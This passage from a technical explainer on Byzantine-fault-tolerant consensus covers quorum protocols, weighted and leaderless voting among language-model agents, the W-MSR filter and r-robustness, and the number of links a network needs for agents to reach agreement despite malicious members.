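- Agents that receive a valid proposal *lock* its value, which means that they refuse others, and they send the leader an acknowledgement.
- The leader decides after 2f + 1 acknowledgements. An agent gives up its lock only on proof that another value was validly locked in the same turn or a later one.

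If messages are late, the turn fails and the next agent leads, with no penalty for the slow agents. When the limit on delays is unknown, the agents make each round longer than the last until rounds are long enough for messages to arrive in time. A group of seven decides at most 32 rounds after the network becomes stable, or 48 without signatures.

This still takes 3f + 1 agents, and signatures do not lower that number here. Suppose there are six agents, two of them malicious, and messages between two pairs of benign agents are very slow. The attackers act towards one pair as if everyone supported 0, and towards the other as if everyone supported 1. Because the other pair might be dead, each pair eventually decides using the attackers' votes, and the two decisions conflict. Signatures cannot prevent this because the attackers have forged nothing. According to Decentralized Thoughts (2023),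 the 1984 version of this work already contained the essence of the CAP theorem.

Benign agents are guaranteed to eventually reach a decision only if their messages to each other get through once the network is stable. Permanently cutting off a benign agent breaks this condition, so that agent counts towards f just as an attacker does.

### Changing the membership by agreement

A group can remove members without risking two conflicting decisions if it votes on changes to its list of members. Raft, a protocol for servers that may crash but do not lie, does this with a transition period, as Educative's *rafts cluster membership changes* explains. During the transition, each decision needs both a majority of the old list and a majority of the new list. After that, the group uses only the new list. A server that has not yet heard about the change still needs a majority of the old list, and any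 such majority includes a server that has heard.

If some members may be malicious, the group needs quorums larger than a majority. To remove B5 from the group of seven, the agents would need five votes from the old seven and five from the new six. Any old quorum and any new quorum share at least three agents, so at least one shared agent is benign.

The drawback is that a membership change needs a quorum of the old members. In the split of four and three, neither side has the five votes needed to remove the other. This prevents contradictory decisions, but it also means that a stalled group cannot recover by voting to change its membership. After the defence has isolated B5 and the attackers have gone silent, B1 to B4 may all be certain that M1 and M2 are malicious, but they still have only four of the five votes they need to remove them.

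Voting on a removal before cutting any links is therefore safer. If M1 and M2 refuse to take part, expelling either of them takes all five benign votes, including the vote of any benign agent under suspicion. An outside operator can rewrite the list without a vote, but must first make sure that no other fragment is still making decisions under the old list. The group can also agree to remove a benign agent that was wrongly flagged, in which case it loses a benign vote.

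### Giving suspects less weight

Castro and Liskov's protocol assumes that benign agents always produce the same result from the same request. Language models asked the same question produce different answers, so some protocols have them vote on the answer of one agent, the leader. In the *weighted Byzantine fault tolerance* of Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models Network*, suspects stay in the group but their votes count for less. The weight that leader i gives to agent j is

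W_ij = α·A_ij + β·B_ij, with α + β = 1,

where A_ij is j's share of the total score for answer quality and B_ij is its share of the total score for trustworthiness. All the weights add up to 1. The leader sends out its answer, and each agent endorses it unless it rates its own answer higher. If the endorsements, including the leader's own, carry more than two thirds of the weight, the leader asks for a second round of confirmation, which also needs about two thirds. If a vote fails because messages are late, the leader tries again with a longer time limit.

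Reducing the attackers' weights can prevent the stall in the example of seven agents. If M1 and M2 have a weight of 0.05 each and the benign agents 0.18 each, then with B5 isolated and the attackers silent, the other four benign agents carry 0.72 and can decide. With equal weights they would carry only 0.57. But if wrong scores give two benign agents 0.05 each and the attackers 0.18 each, all five benign agents together carry only 0.64, and the attackers can stall the vote even if the defence isolates no one. In their proofs, Luo and colleagues limit the number of attackers to a third of the group and treat the attackers' weight as limited in the same way, which does not follow when weights are unequal.

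When agents vote on quality, benign agents who vote no can also use up the margin that a quorum leaves for silent agents. Suppose all seven agents have equal weight and each of the six followers independently endorses the leader's answer with probability 0.8. The answer then passes 90% of the time. If the two attackers stay silent, all four benign followers have to endorse it, and the chance drops to 41%. If the defence also isolates one of those followers, the answer cannot pass.

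Luo and colleagues tested the protocol in simulations based on ten models from around 2024, including GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5. Fifteen volunteers rated the models' answers. Average ratings ranged only from 77.6 to 88.7 out of 100, but after standardisation the quality weights ranged from 0.027 to 0.206. If all ten models voted with α = β = 0.5 and equal trust, the three best-rated would hold 41% of the weight, so losing them would block every decision. If the votes were equal, four models would have to be missing to block every decision.

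In the simulations, the weighted protocol reached agreement more often and faster than three others, including Castro and Liskov's. It did worse without the weights or without a clustering step that lets only some agents vote and sends the result to the rest. But Luo and colleagues drew the trust scores from an assumed distribution instead of measuring them. The results support giving suspects less weight when the trust scores are good, but they don't show what happens when a benign agent gets a bad score.

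### Doing without a leader

A malicious leader can waste a round by proposing an answer that nobody will endorse, and rounds are slow with language models. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, propose a leaderless system called DecentLLMs. Worker agents answer the question in parallel. Evaluator agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as factual and logical consistency, and send their scores to one another. Each evaluator then takes the geometric median of each answer's scores, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' score vectors. A minority of extreme scores has limited influence on this point. The answer with the highest combined score wins, so the system doesn't need to isolate any agent or gather a quorum for a proposal.

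In Jo and Park's experiment, DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds regardless of how many agents were malicious, while the time for two designs with leaders rose almost in proportion to the number of attackers. They simulated the worst case for those designs, in which all the malicious agents lead before any benign one. If a group of seven with two attackers picked its leaders in random order, the first leader would be malicious 29% of the time, and both of the first two leaders would be malicious 5% of the time. The delay matters most when an attacker can predict or influence who leads.

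DecentLLMs also answered 71 of 100 difficult exam questions correctly, compared with 64 for a vote with a two-thirds quorum and 50 for a majority vote. This comparison again favours DecentLLMs, because Jo and Park assumed that the leader always proposed roughly the worst answer that could still win enough votes.

To test resistance to dishonest scoring, Jo and Park added malicious evaluators to eight honest ones. The system chose a correct answer with up to six malicious evaluators. With seven, it chose the attacker's answer, although honest evaluators were still in the majority. The honest evaluators often disagreed widely, and their total scores for one answer ranged from 19 to 100. Jo and Park warn that such disagreement can make the ranking easier to manipulate. They did not observe this in their test, because the malicious answers were bad enough to get low scores from honest evaluators.

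The design still depends on timely messages and working links between agents. It assumes a known limit on message delays, and Jo and Park advise setting generous time limits because some models are slower. If a worker misses the limit, the group loses one candidate answer, a smaller loss than a missing vote in a quorum of five. Losing an evaluator is more serious. If a defence wrongly isolated one of the eight honest evaluators while six malicious ones remained, seven honest evaluators would face six malicious ones, close to the ratio at which the system failed. If the evaluators split into two groups that could not communicate, each group would compute its medians from different scores and could choose a different winner.

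## Discarding extreme messages, and how it can divide benign agents

Agents that average numbers update their values every round from whatever messages have arrived, so they don't need a quorum, and missing messages can't block a vote. But a single malicious agent can pull the whole group to any value by repeating it, as C did in the row of five. A common defence is for each agent to discard the most extreme values it receives. Agents can do this without accusing anyone, but in some networks it divides benign agents as permanently as cutting the links between them would.

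### How the filter works

Much of the theory concerns a filter called W-MSR, short for Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced. Zhang and Sundaram (2011), in *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries*, introduced it, and LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, worked out which networks it succeeds in. Each benign agent assumes that at most F of the neighbours it receives messages from are malicious. In every round it does the following:

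1. It sorts the values it has received.
2. Of the values above its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the lowest values below its own.
3. It replaces its value with a weighted average of its own value and the ones that remain. The weights add up to 1, and none of them may be smaller than some fixed positive minimum.

Suppose F = 1 and an agent that holds 50 receives 3, 18, 21 and 49. None of these is above its own value, so it discards only the 3. With equal weights, it then moves to 34.5, the average of its own value and the three that remain. Older filters of this kind, which date back to 1980s work on fully linked groups, always discard F values from each end and so can lose more useful information.

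The filter protects an agent without identifying which neighbours are malicious. Suppose some malicious neighbours send values higher than every benign agent's. The agent has at most F malicious neighbours, so these values are among the F highest it receives, and step 2 removes them. Step 2 likewise removes values lower than every benign agent's. Any malicious values that survive lie between values that benign agents hold, so including them in the average keeps the result within the benign agents' range. Benign agents therefore never leave the range of their starting values, whatever the shape of the network. Each agent needs to know only its neighbours' values and F, not the layout of the network.

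An attacker can still influence where in that range the group ends up. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated fourteen agents, with the most-linked one malicious. With plain averaging, the attacker pulled the others outside their starting range and kept them from agreeing. With the filter set to F = 1, the benign agents agreed on a value inside the range, although the attacker could have steered them to any value in it by holding that value from the start.

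A fixed threshold, where agents ignore any value that differs from their own by more than a set amount, gives weaker protection. Zhang and Sundaram point out that an attacker can wait until the others have nearly agreed, then change its value slowly, staying just within the threshold, and lead the group to any value.

In the row of five, with C malicious and repeating 60, the filter prevents the damage that plain averaging allowed by keeping the four benign agents within their starting range of 10 to 50, but they do not agree. A holds 10 and hears only from B, whose 20 is the one value above A's own, so A discards it and stays at 10. B discards both A's 10 and C's 60 and stays at 20. On the other side of C, D discards the 60 and drifts up to E's 50.

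### Two groups that never agree

C was the only connection between the two sides of that row, so any defence against C would have divided the row. The filter can also divide a much better connected network that contains no attacker. LeBlanc and colleagues proved this with a family of networks made of two fully linked groups, and Zhang and colleagues describe the simplest of these networks.

One example network has eight benign agents, X1 to X4 and Y1 to Y4. The X agents are all linked to one another, as are the Y agents, and each X agent is also linked to the Y agent with the same number. All links run both ways. The X agents start at 0, the Y agents start at 10, and every agent filters with F = 1.

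X1 receives 0 from each of the other three X agents and 10 from Y1. The 10 is the only value above its own, so X1 discards it, averages the zeros, and stays at 0. Y1 receives three tens and a zero, discards the zero, and stays at 10. The other six agents do the same, so all eight messages between the groups are discarded and no value changes. Every later round is identical.

Without the filter, the two groups would have agreed. Each agent would have averaged its own value with three others from its group and one from the other group. After one round, the X agents would have held 2 and the Y agents 8. The gap would have kept shrinking by two fifths per round until every agent was close to 5.

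This failure occurs even though the network meets the classical conditions. Its connectivity is κ = 4, and tolerating one attacker by relaying messages requires only κ ≥ 3 and at least four agents. Even with fifty agents in each group and one outside link per agent, which raises κ to 50, the filter with F = 1 still prevents the groups from agreeing.

The agents in each group don't have to start with the same value for this to happen. If every X agent starts below every Y agent, the highest value an X agent receives always comes from its neighbour in Y, so the X agent always discards it. Each group then settles on a value within its own starting range. When high and low values are mixed across both groups, agents keep some of the values they receive from the other group, and the groups may agree. The filter is therefore most likely to prevent agreement when benign agents' starting values differ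 between groups with few links to each other, as they might for two clusters of sensors in rooms at different temperatures.

Setting F too high can cause the same failure. LeBlanc and colleagues show a version in which each of the eight agents has two links to the other group, which raises κ to 5. If the agents filter with F = 1, they tolerate any one attacker that sends everyone the same value. If they filter with F = 2, each agent discards both values it receives from the other group, and the two groups can stay at 0 and 10 forever, even with no attacker.

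### What robustness measures

Each agent filters its messages separately, so connectivity, which describes what a group of agents hears collectively, is the wrong measure. The X agents together hear from four outsiders, but each of them hears from only one. Zhang and Sundaram therefore introduced a stricter property. A set of agents is *r-reachable* if at least one agent in it has r or more neighbours outside the set. A network is *r-robust* if, of any two non-empty sets of agents with no members in common, at least one is r-reachable.

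In the example, each agent in X or Y has at most one neighbour outside its own set. Both sets are therefore only 1-reachable, so the network is only 1-robust even though its connectivity is 4.

LeBlanc and colleagues proved that a network must be (F + 1)-robust for the filter to guarantee agreement. If it is not, it contains two sets in which every agent has at most F neighbours outside its own set. When one set starts at the lowest value in the network and the other at the highest, every agent in them discards all the values it receives from outside its set, just as the X and Y agents do.

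Adding one link between X1 and Y2 makes the example 2-robust. X1 now receives two tens, discards one and uses the other, so it moves from 0 to 2. Y2 receives two zeros and moves from 10 to 8. In the next round, the other X agents still discard their outside value, but they use X1's 2 and start to rise, while the other Y agents start to fall. With no attackers, all eight agents end up at the same value.

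Every r-robust network has a connectivity of at least r, but a network with connectivity r need not be r-robust, as the two groups show. Robustness and connectivity can even rank networks in opposite orders. The network with two outside links per agent has κ = 5 but is only 2-robust, while LeBlanc and colleagues give one with κ = 3 that is 3-robust. A network is 1-robust exactly when it has a directed spanning tree, which is the condition for plain averaging to work. A network of n agents can be at most ⌈n/2⌉-robust, where the brackets mean rounding up. A fully linked group reaches this maximum, so eight fully linked agents are 4-robust.

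One-way links can increase the difference between a network's robustness and its connectivity. Usevitch and Panagou (2017), in *r-Robustness and (r, s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs*, give a network that is only 1-robust, although its connectivity would be 4 if its links were two-way.

### Why (2F + 1)-robustness is enough

A network is r-robust if, for any two sets of agents with no member in common, at least one set contains an agent with at least r neighbours outside that set. If every agent loses up to k of its incoming links, that agent still has at least r − k of those neighbours, so the remaining network is at least (r − k)-robust.

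The lemma explains why the filter always succeeds in a (2F + 1)-robust network when no benign agent has more than F malicious neighbours. Removing the malicious agents takes at most F incoming links from each benign agent, so the remaining network is (F + 1)-robust.

If the benign agents never agree, their highest and lowest values stay some distance apart. Some benign agents then have values close to the highest (the high set), and others have values close to the lowest (the low set). At least one of these sets contains an agent with F + 1 benign neighbours outside its set. If that agent is in the high set, all F + 1 of those neighbours hold lower values than it does. The filter discards at most F values from below, so the agent keeps at least one of theirs. Every value it keeps has at least a fixed minimum weight, so the agent moves down by a definite amount and leaves the high set.

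The same argument applies in the next round to the agents that remain. Within as many rounds as there are benign agents, one of the two sets is empty, so the highest benign value has fallen or the lowest has risen. LeBlanc and colleagues show that the values would eventually have to move past their supposed limits, which is a contradiction, so the benign agents do agree.

An agent discards at most 2F messages per round. The lemma also shows that a (2F + 1)-robust network stays 1-robust when each agent loses 2F incoming links, so the messages that get through always form a spanning tree, though perhaps a different one each round.

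The guarantee does not extend to 2F-robust networks. For every F, LeBlanc and colleagues constructed one in which the filter can keep benign agents from agreeing. For F = 1, the network has ten agents, including two benign ones, P and Q, that each receive messages from only two others. P starts at 0, Q at 10 and the other benign agents at 5. Two agents are malicious, but no benign agent has more than one of them as a neighbour. One is P's neighbour and keeps sending 0, and the other is Q's neighbour and keeps sending 10. P receives 0 and 5, discards the 5 because it is the only value above its own, and stays at 0. Q likewise discards its 5 and stays at 10.

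This doesn't mean that every 2F-robust network fails. Whether one does depends on its layout and on which agents the attackers control.

### Attackers in the right places

If the network contains at most F attackers in all, rather than F near each benign agent, the requirement can be lower. But the attackers may then occupy the few positions through which two groups receive each other's values. LeBlanc and colleagues illustrate this with a 3-robust network and F = 2, in which two sets of agents have only two members in total with three neighbours outside their own set. If those two are the attackers and never change their values, all the benign agents in both sets discard every value from outside their own set.

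One way to rule this out is to count the agents that have enough neighbours outside their own set. A network is *(r, s)-robust* if, for any two non-empty sets of agents with no member in common, either every agent in one of the sets has at least r neighbours outside its set, or at least s agents in the two sets together do. With s = 1, this is the same as r-robustness.

If there are at most F attackers in total and each sends the same value to everyone, the filter guarantees agreement if and only if the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. If the network is not that robust, some pair of sets contains at most F agents that hear from at least F + 1 agents outside their own set, and the attackers can take over exactly those agents. If it is, the attackers cannot take over every such agent in a high set and a low set, so at least one benign agent still hears from at least F + 1 agents outside its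 own set. That agent can discard only F of their values, so it must use at least one.

Usevitch and Panagou note that any (r + s − 1)-robust network is also (r, s)-robust. Every (2F + 1)-robust network therefore meets this condition, and so do some less robust networks.

The two groups of four, with the extra link between X1 and Y2, are (2, 2)-robust and so tolerate one attacker of this kind. Suppose X1 is malicious and sends 0 to everyone. Y2 receives zeros from both X1 and X2 but can discard only one, so its value begins to fall. The other Y agents follow it, and all the benign agents reach 0, which is within their starting range.

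The outcome changes if X1 can send different values to different neighbours, with 0 going to the X agents and 10 to the Y agents. Y2 then receives only one zero, from X2, and discards it, so the X group stays at 0 and the Y group at 10.

| Attackers | What the network needs for the filter to guarantee agreement |
|---|---|
| At most F in all, each sending everyone the same value | (F + 1, F + 1)-robustness, which is both necessary and sufficient |
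| At most F near any benign agent, each sending everyone the same value | (2F + 1)-robustness is sufficient, and (F + 1)-robustness is necessary |
| At most F in all or near any benign agent, free to send different values | The benign agents by themselves must form an (F + 1)-robust network |

The condition in the last row depends on which agents are malicious, which nobody knows in advance. A designer can satisfy it for every possible set of malicious agents by making the whole network (2F + 1)-robust.

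### No simple rule does better

Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012), in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs*, showed that replacing the filter with another rule of the same general kind would not bring the two groups together. Their result covers every rule that keeps benign agents within their starting range and computes an agent's next value only from its current value and the values it has just received. Such a rule has no memory of earlier rounds and does not relay messages.

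Their condition covers every way of dividing the network into four sets, M, L, C and R. The set M contains at most F agents, who may be malicious. L and R each contain at least one agent, and C contains everyone else. For each such division, at least one of the following must hold:

- Some agent in L receives messages from at least F + 1 agents in C and R.
- Some agent in R receives messages from at least F + 1 agents in C and L.

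If the condition fails for some division, no rule of this kind can guarantee agreement. Let the agents in L hold 0, those in R hold 10 and those in C something in between. The agents in M are malicious and send −5 to L and 15 to R. An agent in L then receives zeros from its own set, at most F higher values from C and R, and at most F copies of −5. If the senders of −5 are lying, the benign values may all be 0 or more, so the agent must not go below 0. If the senders of the higher values are lying, the benign values may all be 0 or less, so it must not go above 0. Since the agent cannot tell which senders are lying, it has to stay at 0. Agents in R have to stay at 10 for the same reason.

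The argument also works when M is empty. In the example with two groups of four, X1 must allow for Y1 being its one malicious neighbour, so any safe rule without memory keeps X1 at 0. Every such rule stalls there, even though all eight agents are benign.

Vaidya and colleagues proved that, when the condition holds, benign agents reach agreement if each one discards the F highest and F lowest values it receives and averages the rest. They also bounded how quickly this happens. For seven fully linked agents with F = 2, their bound implies that the range of the benign agents' values shrinks by at least a sixth in every round.

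The condition is closely related to robustness, because L and R are two sets that share no members. LeBlanc and colleagues restate the condition as requiring the network to remain (F + 1)-robust after any F agents are removed. It also implies that the network needs more than 3F agents and that each agent needs at least 2F + 1 incoming links.

A fully linked group meets the condition once it has 3F + 1 members. Removing F agents leaves at least 2F + 1. Among 2F + 1 agents, the smaller of any two separate sets has at most F members, so each member hears from at least F + 1 agents outside the set. Filtering in a fully linked group therefore requires no more agents than the classical protocols do.

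However, a group of exactly that size can fail to agree if even a few links are missing. Vaidya and colleagues give an example with F = 2 and seven agents, numbered 0 to 6, in which each agent hears from five of the other six. Agents 5 and 6 are malicious. If agents 0 and 2 hold the value 0 and agents 1, 3 and 4 hold 10, the attackers can keep every benign agent from changing its value by sending each one the value it already holds. The only missing links that matter here are those from agent 1 to agent 0 and from agent 3 to agent 2. So if two benign members of a fully linked group of seven each stop listening to one other benign member, two attackers can prevent agreement without sending any extreme values.

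A network can have high connectivity and still fall far short of what these rules need. Vaidya and colleagues give the example of the hypercube, in which each agent has one link along each of d dimensions. With ten dimensions it has 1,024 agents and κ = 10, enough for relay protocols to tolerate four attackers. But if the hypercube is split in half along any dimension, each agent has exactly one neighbour in the other half. The network is therefore only 1-robust, and the filter can stall with F = 1.

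A rule can avoid this limit by using more information. Vaidya and colleagues note that a method that keeps a history of past values needs only κ ≥ 2F + 1 when every message reaches all of the sender's neighbours. Zhang and Sundaram point out that such methods require each agent to know the whole network and usually take a lot of computation.

A rule can also avoid the stall by giving up the guarantee that values stay in the benign range. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (2022) proposes limiting how far a message can change its receiver's value instead of discarding the message. In the experiment, ten benign agents and two attackers trained machine-learning models together in a network of two tightly linked groups. No attacker was attached to the links between the groups. When the groups held different kinds of data, agents that used a trimmed mean (a filter much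 like W-MSR) or a geometric median ignored everything from the other group. Only the clipping rule brought the groups to agreement. The stall can therefore happen in realistic tasks, although this network was chosen to produce it.

### When filtering amounts to cutting

Later in 2012, Vaidya and colleagues restated their condition in a form that describes filtering as the removal of links. It requires that deleting any set of up to F agents, and then any F or fewer more incoming links at each remaining agent, always leaves exactly one *source component*, a set of agents who can all reach one another and who hear from nobody outside the set. Two source components would be separate fragments, because neither would hear from the other.

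A filter with parameter F can therefore do as much harm as a defence that permanently removes F agents and cuts F incoming links at every other agent. In the two groups of four, deleting each agent's single outside link is enough to leave two source components, even if no agents are removed.

Unlike a cut, a filter can restore a connection by itself. Zhang and Sundaram describe the links in a filtered network as switching on and off depending on the agents' values. But the two groups stay divided because their values don't change, so the filter discards the same extreme messages every time.

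Losing links temporarily does much less harm. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that the filter still leads to agreement if the network is robust enough in at least one of every c rounds, for some fixed c, however poorly connected it is in the others. When they tested this by randomly removing about half of the one-way links in nine of every ten rounds, their fourteen agents still agreed despite the attacker, but more slowly. In the two groups of four, the additional link between X1 and Y2 would need to work only once every ten rounds for everyone to agree. A defence that regularly restores the links it suspends can therefore keep a guarantee of agreement that would be lost if the cuts were permanent.

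The link-removal lemma also gives a way to calculate how many links a group can afford to lose. Suppose that the network is r-robust, that each benign agent permanently stops listening to up to k of its neighbours, and that at most u malicious agents remain among those it still listens to. The remaining network is at least (r − k)-robust, so filtering with parameter u is certain to work whenever

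r ≥ k + 2u + 1.

This has the same form as the condition κ ≥ q + 2u + 1 for exact agreement after q agents are removed, with robustness in place of connectivity. But here the agents don't have to agree on which agents to remove. Each can keep its own list of suspects, because the lemma limits only how many links each agent loses, not which ones.

Eleven fully linked agents, for example, are 6-robust. With one attacker left, they need to be only 3-robust, so each agent can ignore three others of its choice and the benign agents will still agree. The eight fully linked agents are 4-robust, so each can ignore only one. These numbers are guaranteed to be safe, but agents in a particular network may be able to ignore more.

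When messages can be delayed without limit, Vaidya and colleagues have each agent continue once it has heard from all but F of its neighbours. The F missing messages may all come from benign agents, and the filter may then discard F more. Their condition therefore requires an agent in L or R to receive messages from at least 2F + 1 agents outside its set, instead of F + 1. The group needs more than 5F members, so with F = 2 the minimum rises from seven agents to eleven.

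For a small group, a designer can check the condition by going through every possible division. Anand and Pappas checked the partition condition this way for one of the networks in their tests with language models and found that it holds for up to four malicious agents and fails for five. This soon becomes impractical as networks grow, since eight agents give 3,025 pairs of sets to compare and twenty give about 1.7 billion. Zhang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network is r-robust is coNP-complete for any r ≥ 2, so no known method is fast in all cases.

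Networks that form at random are less of a concern. Zhang and colleagues studied large networks in which each possible link exists with the same probability, independently of the others. As that probability rises, the network becomes r-robust at essentially the same point as its connectivity reaches r. Highly connected networks with low robustness, like the two groups of four, are therefore unlikely to form this way. They are more likely when somebody builds a system from tightly linked teams with only a few links between them. Designers can avoid the problem by choosing a layout with a known robustness, and *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) shows how to do so with the fewest links.

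## What it costs to build a network that survives filtering

The filter is certain to work against F malicious neighbours per benign agent if the network is (2F + 1)-robust. But a network of n agents can be at most ⌈n/2⌉-robust, because if the agents are split into two groups as equal in size as possible, no agent can have more neighbours in the other group than that group has members.

Seven agents can therefore reach a robustness of at most 4. The guarantee requires a robustness of 2F + 1 to tolerate F attackers, which is 3 for one attacker and 5 for two. It therefore covers seven agents against only one attacker, and a group needs nine agents to be covered against two. In general, the guarantee requires at least 4F + 1 agents, compared with 3F + 1 for the classical protocols. The 2F + 1 condition is stricter than necessary, though, since seven fully linked agents do tolerate two attackers.

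### The fewest links that will do

A fully linked group always has the maximum possible robustness, but it can reach that maximum with fewer links. Lee and Panagou (2024) worked out the minimum number in *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs*. For n agents, with γ = ⌈n/2⌉, it is 3γ(γ − 1)/2 links if n is odd, and γ(3γ − 2)/2 + 1, rounded down, if n is even.

For odd n, the proof first shows that a network with maximum robustness must contain γ + 1 agents who are all linked to one another, which takes γ(γ + 1)/2 links. These agents form one set, and the remaining γ − 2 form another. The smaller set has too few members to give anyone in the larger set γ outside neighbours, so one of its own members must have γ links into the larger set. That agent is then moved to the larger set, and the same argument applies to those left behind. Each of the γ − 2 moves accounts for γ more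 links, and adding these to the links among the first γ + 1 agents gives the total.

The construction follows the proof. With seven agents, γ is 4. The designer links five agents to one another, which takes 10 links, and connects each of the other two to any four of those five, which takes 8 more. These 18 links give the same 4-robustness as the 21 links of a fully linked group. For an even number of agents, the designer links γ of them to every other agent, then removes the link within each of ⌈(γ − 2)/2⌉ non-overlapping pairs of those γ agents.

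| Agents | Highest robustness | Fewest links that reach it | Links if fully linked | Attackers near each benign agent (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 18 | 21 | 1 |
| 9 | 5 | 30 | 36 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 33 | 45 | 2 |
| 30 | 15 | 323 | 435 | 7 |
| 300 | 150 | 33,601 | 44,850 | 74 |

The share of links that can be left out settles at about a quarter. It drops to almost nothing if the group must withstand the largest possible number of attackers that send everyone the same value. According to *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, an odd-sized group must then be fully linked, and a group of 30 needs 428 of its 435 links.

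A network needs far fewer links when the group expects few attackers. According to Zhang and colleagues, an r-robust network stays r-robust when a new agent links to any r of its members. A designer can therefore start with the smallest network that tolerates F attackers, which has 4F + 1 agents, and give each new agent 2F + 1 links. A network of n agents built this way has (2F + 1)(n − F − 1) links. For F = 1, that is 15 links for seven agents and 294 for a hundred. Linking every pair of a hundred agents would take 4,950.

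However, a network built with the minimum number of links can fail to reach agreement if it loses even one. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* reports a simulation on the nine-agent network with 30 links, in which two attackers sent 100 to some agents and −100 to the rest. The seven benign agents reached agreement, but when one link was removed, they failed to do so from the same starting values.

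The formula r ≥ k + 2u + 1 gives the robustness the filter needs after a defence cuts agents off. If everyone in the nine-agent network stops listening to one of the two attackers, the filter needs a robustness of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the network has 5. If everyone stops listening to a benign agent instead, the filter needs 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, so agreement is no longer guaranteed. A few extra links can be enough to allow for some mistaken cuts. Seven agents with 15 links tolerate one attacker but no mistaken cuts, while the 18-link network lets each agent wrongly ignore one neighbour.

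In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) connected seven language-model agents in a minimum-link network, where every link adds text to process. They set F = 3. At that value, 4-robustness guarantees only that a spanning tree survives when each agent discards three messages.

### Relaying messages instead of adding links

Agents can also make better use of their existing links by relaying the values they receive. In *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, Liwei Yuan and Hideaki Ishii extend W-MSR so that each agent also receives values from agents up to l links away, along with the path each value took. Robustness then depends on separate paths instead of direct neighbours. An agent has r outside sources if r paths of at most l links reach it from outside its set, meet only at that agent, and don't pass through a suspected relay.

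A ring of four agents, numbered in order, can be split into the pairs 1–2 and 3–4. Each agent has only one neighbour in the other pair, so the ordinary filter can stall. If the agents relay values over two links, agents 3 and 4 each receive values from both agents 1 and 2, one directly and the other through their partner. Yuan and Ishii simulated this ring with agent 1 malicious. The three benign agents failed to reach agreement under the ordinary filter but reached it with two-link relaying, even though agent 1 also falsified the values it passed on.

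Dolev proved that one attacker can prevent exact agreement in this same ring. Yuan and Ishii's result is consistent with that proof because they assume the attacker sends the same messages to both neighbours. If the attacker can send them different messages, every agent needs at least 2F + 1 incoming links, and agents in a ring have only two.

When agents relay each other's values, an attacker can falsify every value it passes on as well as its own, so discarding the F highest values is no longer enough. Yuan and Ishii have each agent discard the largest batch of extreme values that F agents could have produced or altered. In their example, F = 1 and agent 1 holds 2. It receives 4, 100 and 10 directly from agents 2, 3 and 5. The same three agents also relay agent 4's value, which is 8, but agent 3 is malicious and relays it as 100. Agent 1 discards both 100s because they came through agent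 3, so a single attacker could have falsified both. It keeps the 10 because no single agent could have falsified that value as well. Agent 1 then moves to 6.4, the average of its own value and the four that remain.

To apply this rule, every agent needs a map of the network up to l links away, which ordinary filtering doesn't require. A defence that cuts links therefore also has to update these maps. Otherwise agents can't tell a path silenced by a cut from one on which an attacker is withholding messages. Lost messages cause a similar problem. Yuan and Ishii suggest treating a path that often loses messages as if it contained a faulty agent, but this could lead agents to suspect benign relays.

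Relayed values also take longer to arrive. When messages are delayed and agents update at different times, the agents may use different versions of an attacker's value. The robustness that guarantees agreement despite F attackers in total then rises from (F + 1, F + 1)-robustness to (2F + 1)-robustness, both measured with l-link relaying.

Yuan and Ishii tested relaying on a simulated grid of 100 sensors with up to 11 attackers, and counted a run as successful if the benign values were within 1 of each other after 70 rounds. Two-link relaying raised the success rate for almost every number of attackers, most clearly with six or fewer attackers and short-range sensors. Relaying over a third link added little. Part of the reason may be that relaying can't make up for too few direct links. Every agent still needs at least 2F direct links, and the ceiling of ⌈n/2⌉ doesn't change.

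Relaying can still save many links. *Dynamic Leader-Follower Consensus with Adversaries* (2025) applies it to groups whose followers have to track a leader's value. One of its example networks has 33 links, some of them two-way, where an earlier condition would have required 55 one-way links.

### Random networks and planned ones

In large networks whose links form at random, connectivity r and r-robustness appear together. Zhang and colleagues show that this happens when the probability of each link is about

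p = (ln n + (r − 1) ln ln n) / n

For 1,000 agents and r = 3, this gives p ≈ 0.011, or about eleven links per agent and 5,400 in all. The formula describes the limit for very large networks, so these numbers are rough. A planned network of the same size can be 3-robust with 2,994 links.

The two properties appear together because, in a random network, the last obstacle to both is usually a single agent with fewer than r links. Links form at random, regardless of how the agents are grouped, so by the time every agent has at least r links, any set of two or more agents, up to half the network, almost certainly includes one with at least r links to agents outside the set.

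Planned networks can lack this property because planners think in terms of groups and may treat a second link between two teams as redundant. Two fully linked teams of 500, with each agent also linked to one agent on the other team as in the two groups of four, use 250,000 links and are still only 1-robust. A random network with a small fraction of those links would be more robust.

Physical distance can produce the same pattern without anyone planning it. Zhang and colleagues also studied agents that link to everyone within a fixed range. If the agents are spread along a line more than three times as long as that range, connectivity r and r-robustness are equivalent. They are not equivalent on a plane, because two tight clusters can sit just within range of each other, so that each agent reaches exactly one member of the other cluster.

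### What an operator can check

Computing robustness exactly is slow in general. Proving that a network is not r-robust takes only one pair of sets in which no agent has r neighbours outside its own set. There seems to be no comparably short proof that a network is r-robust, because every pair of sets must contain an agent with r neighbours outside its own set. Saulnier, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs*, checked simulated robot teams exhaustively and stopped at 19 robots, since the number of pairs roughly triples with each robot added.

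An r-robust network has connectivity of at least r, at least r neighbours for every agent, and at least 3r(r − 1)/2 links, however many agents it has. These conditions are quick to check, and a network that fails any of them is not r-robust. For example, a network with 100 links can be at most 8-robust, because a 9-robust network needs at least 108.

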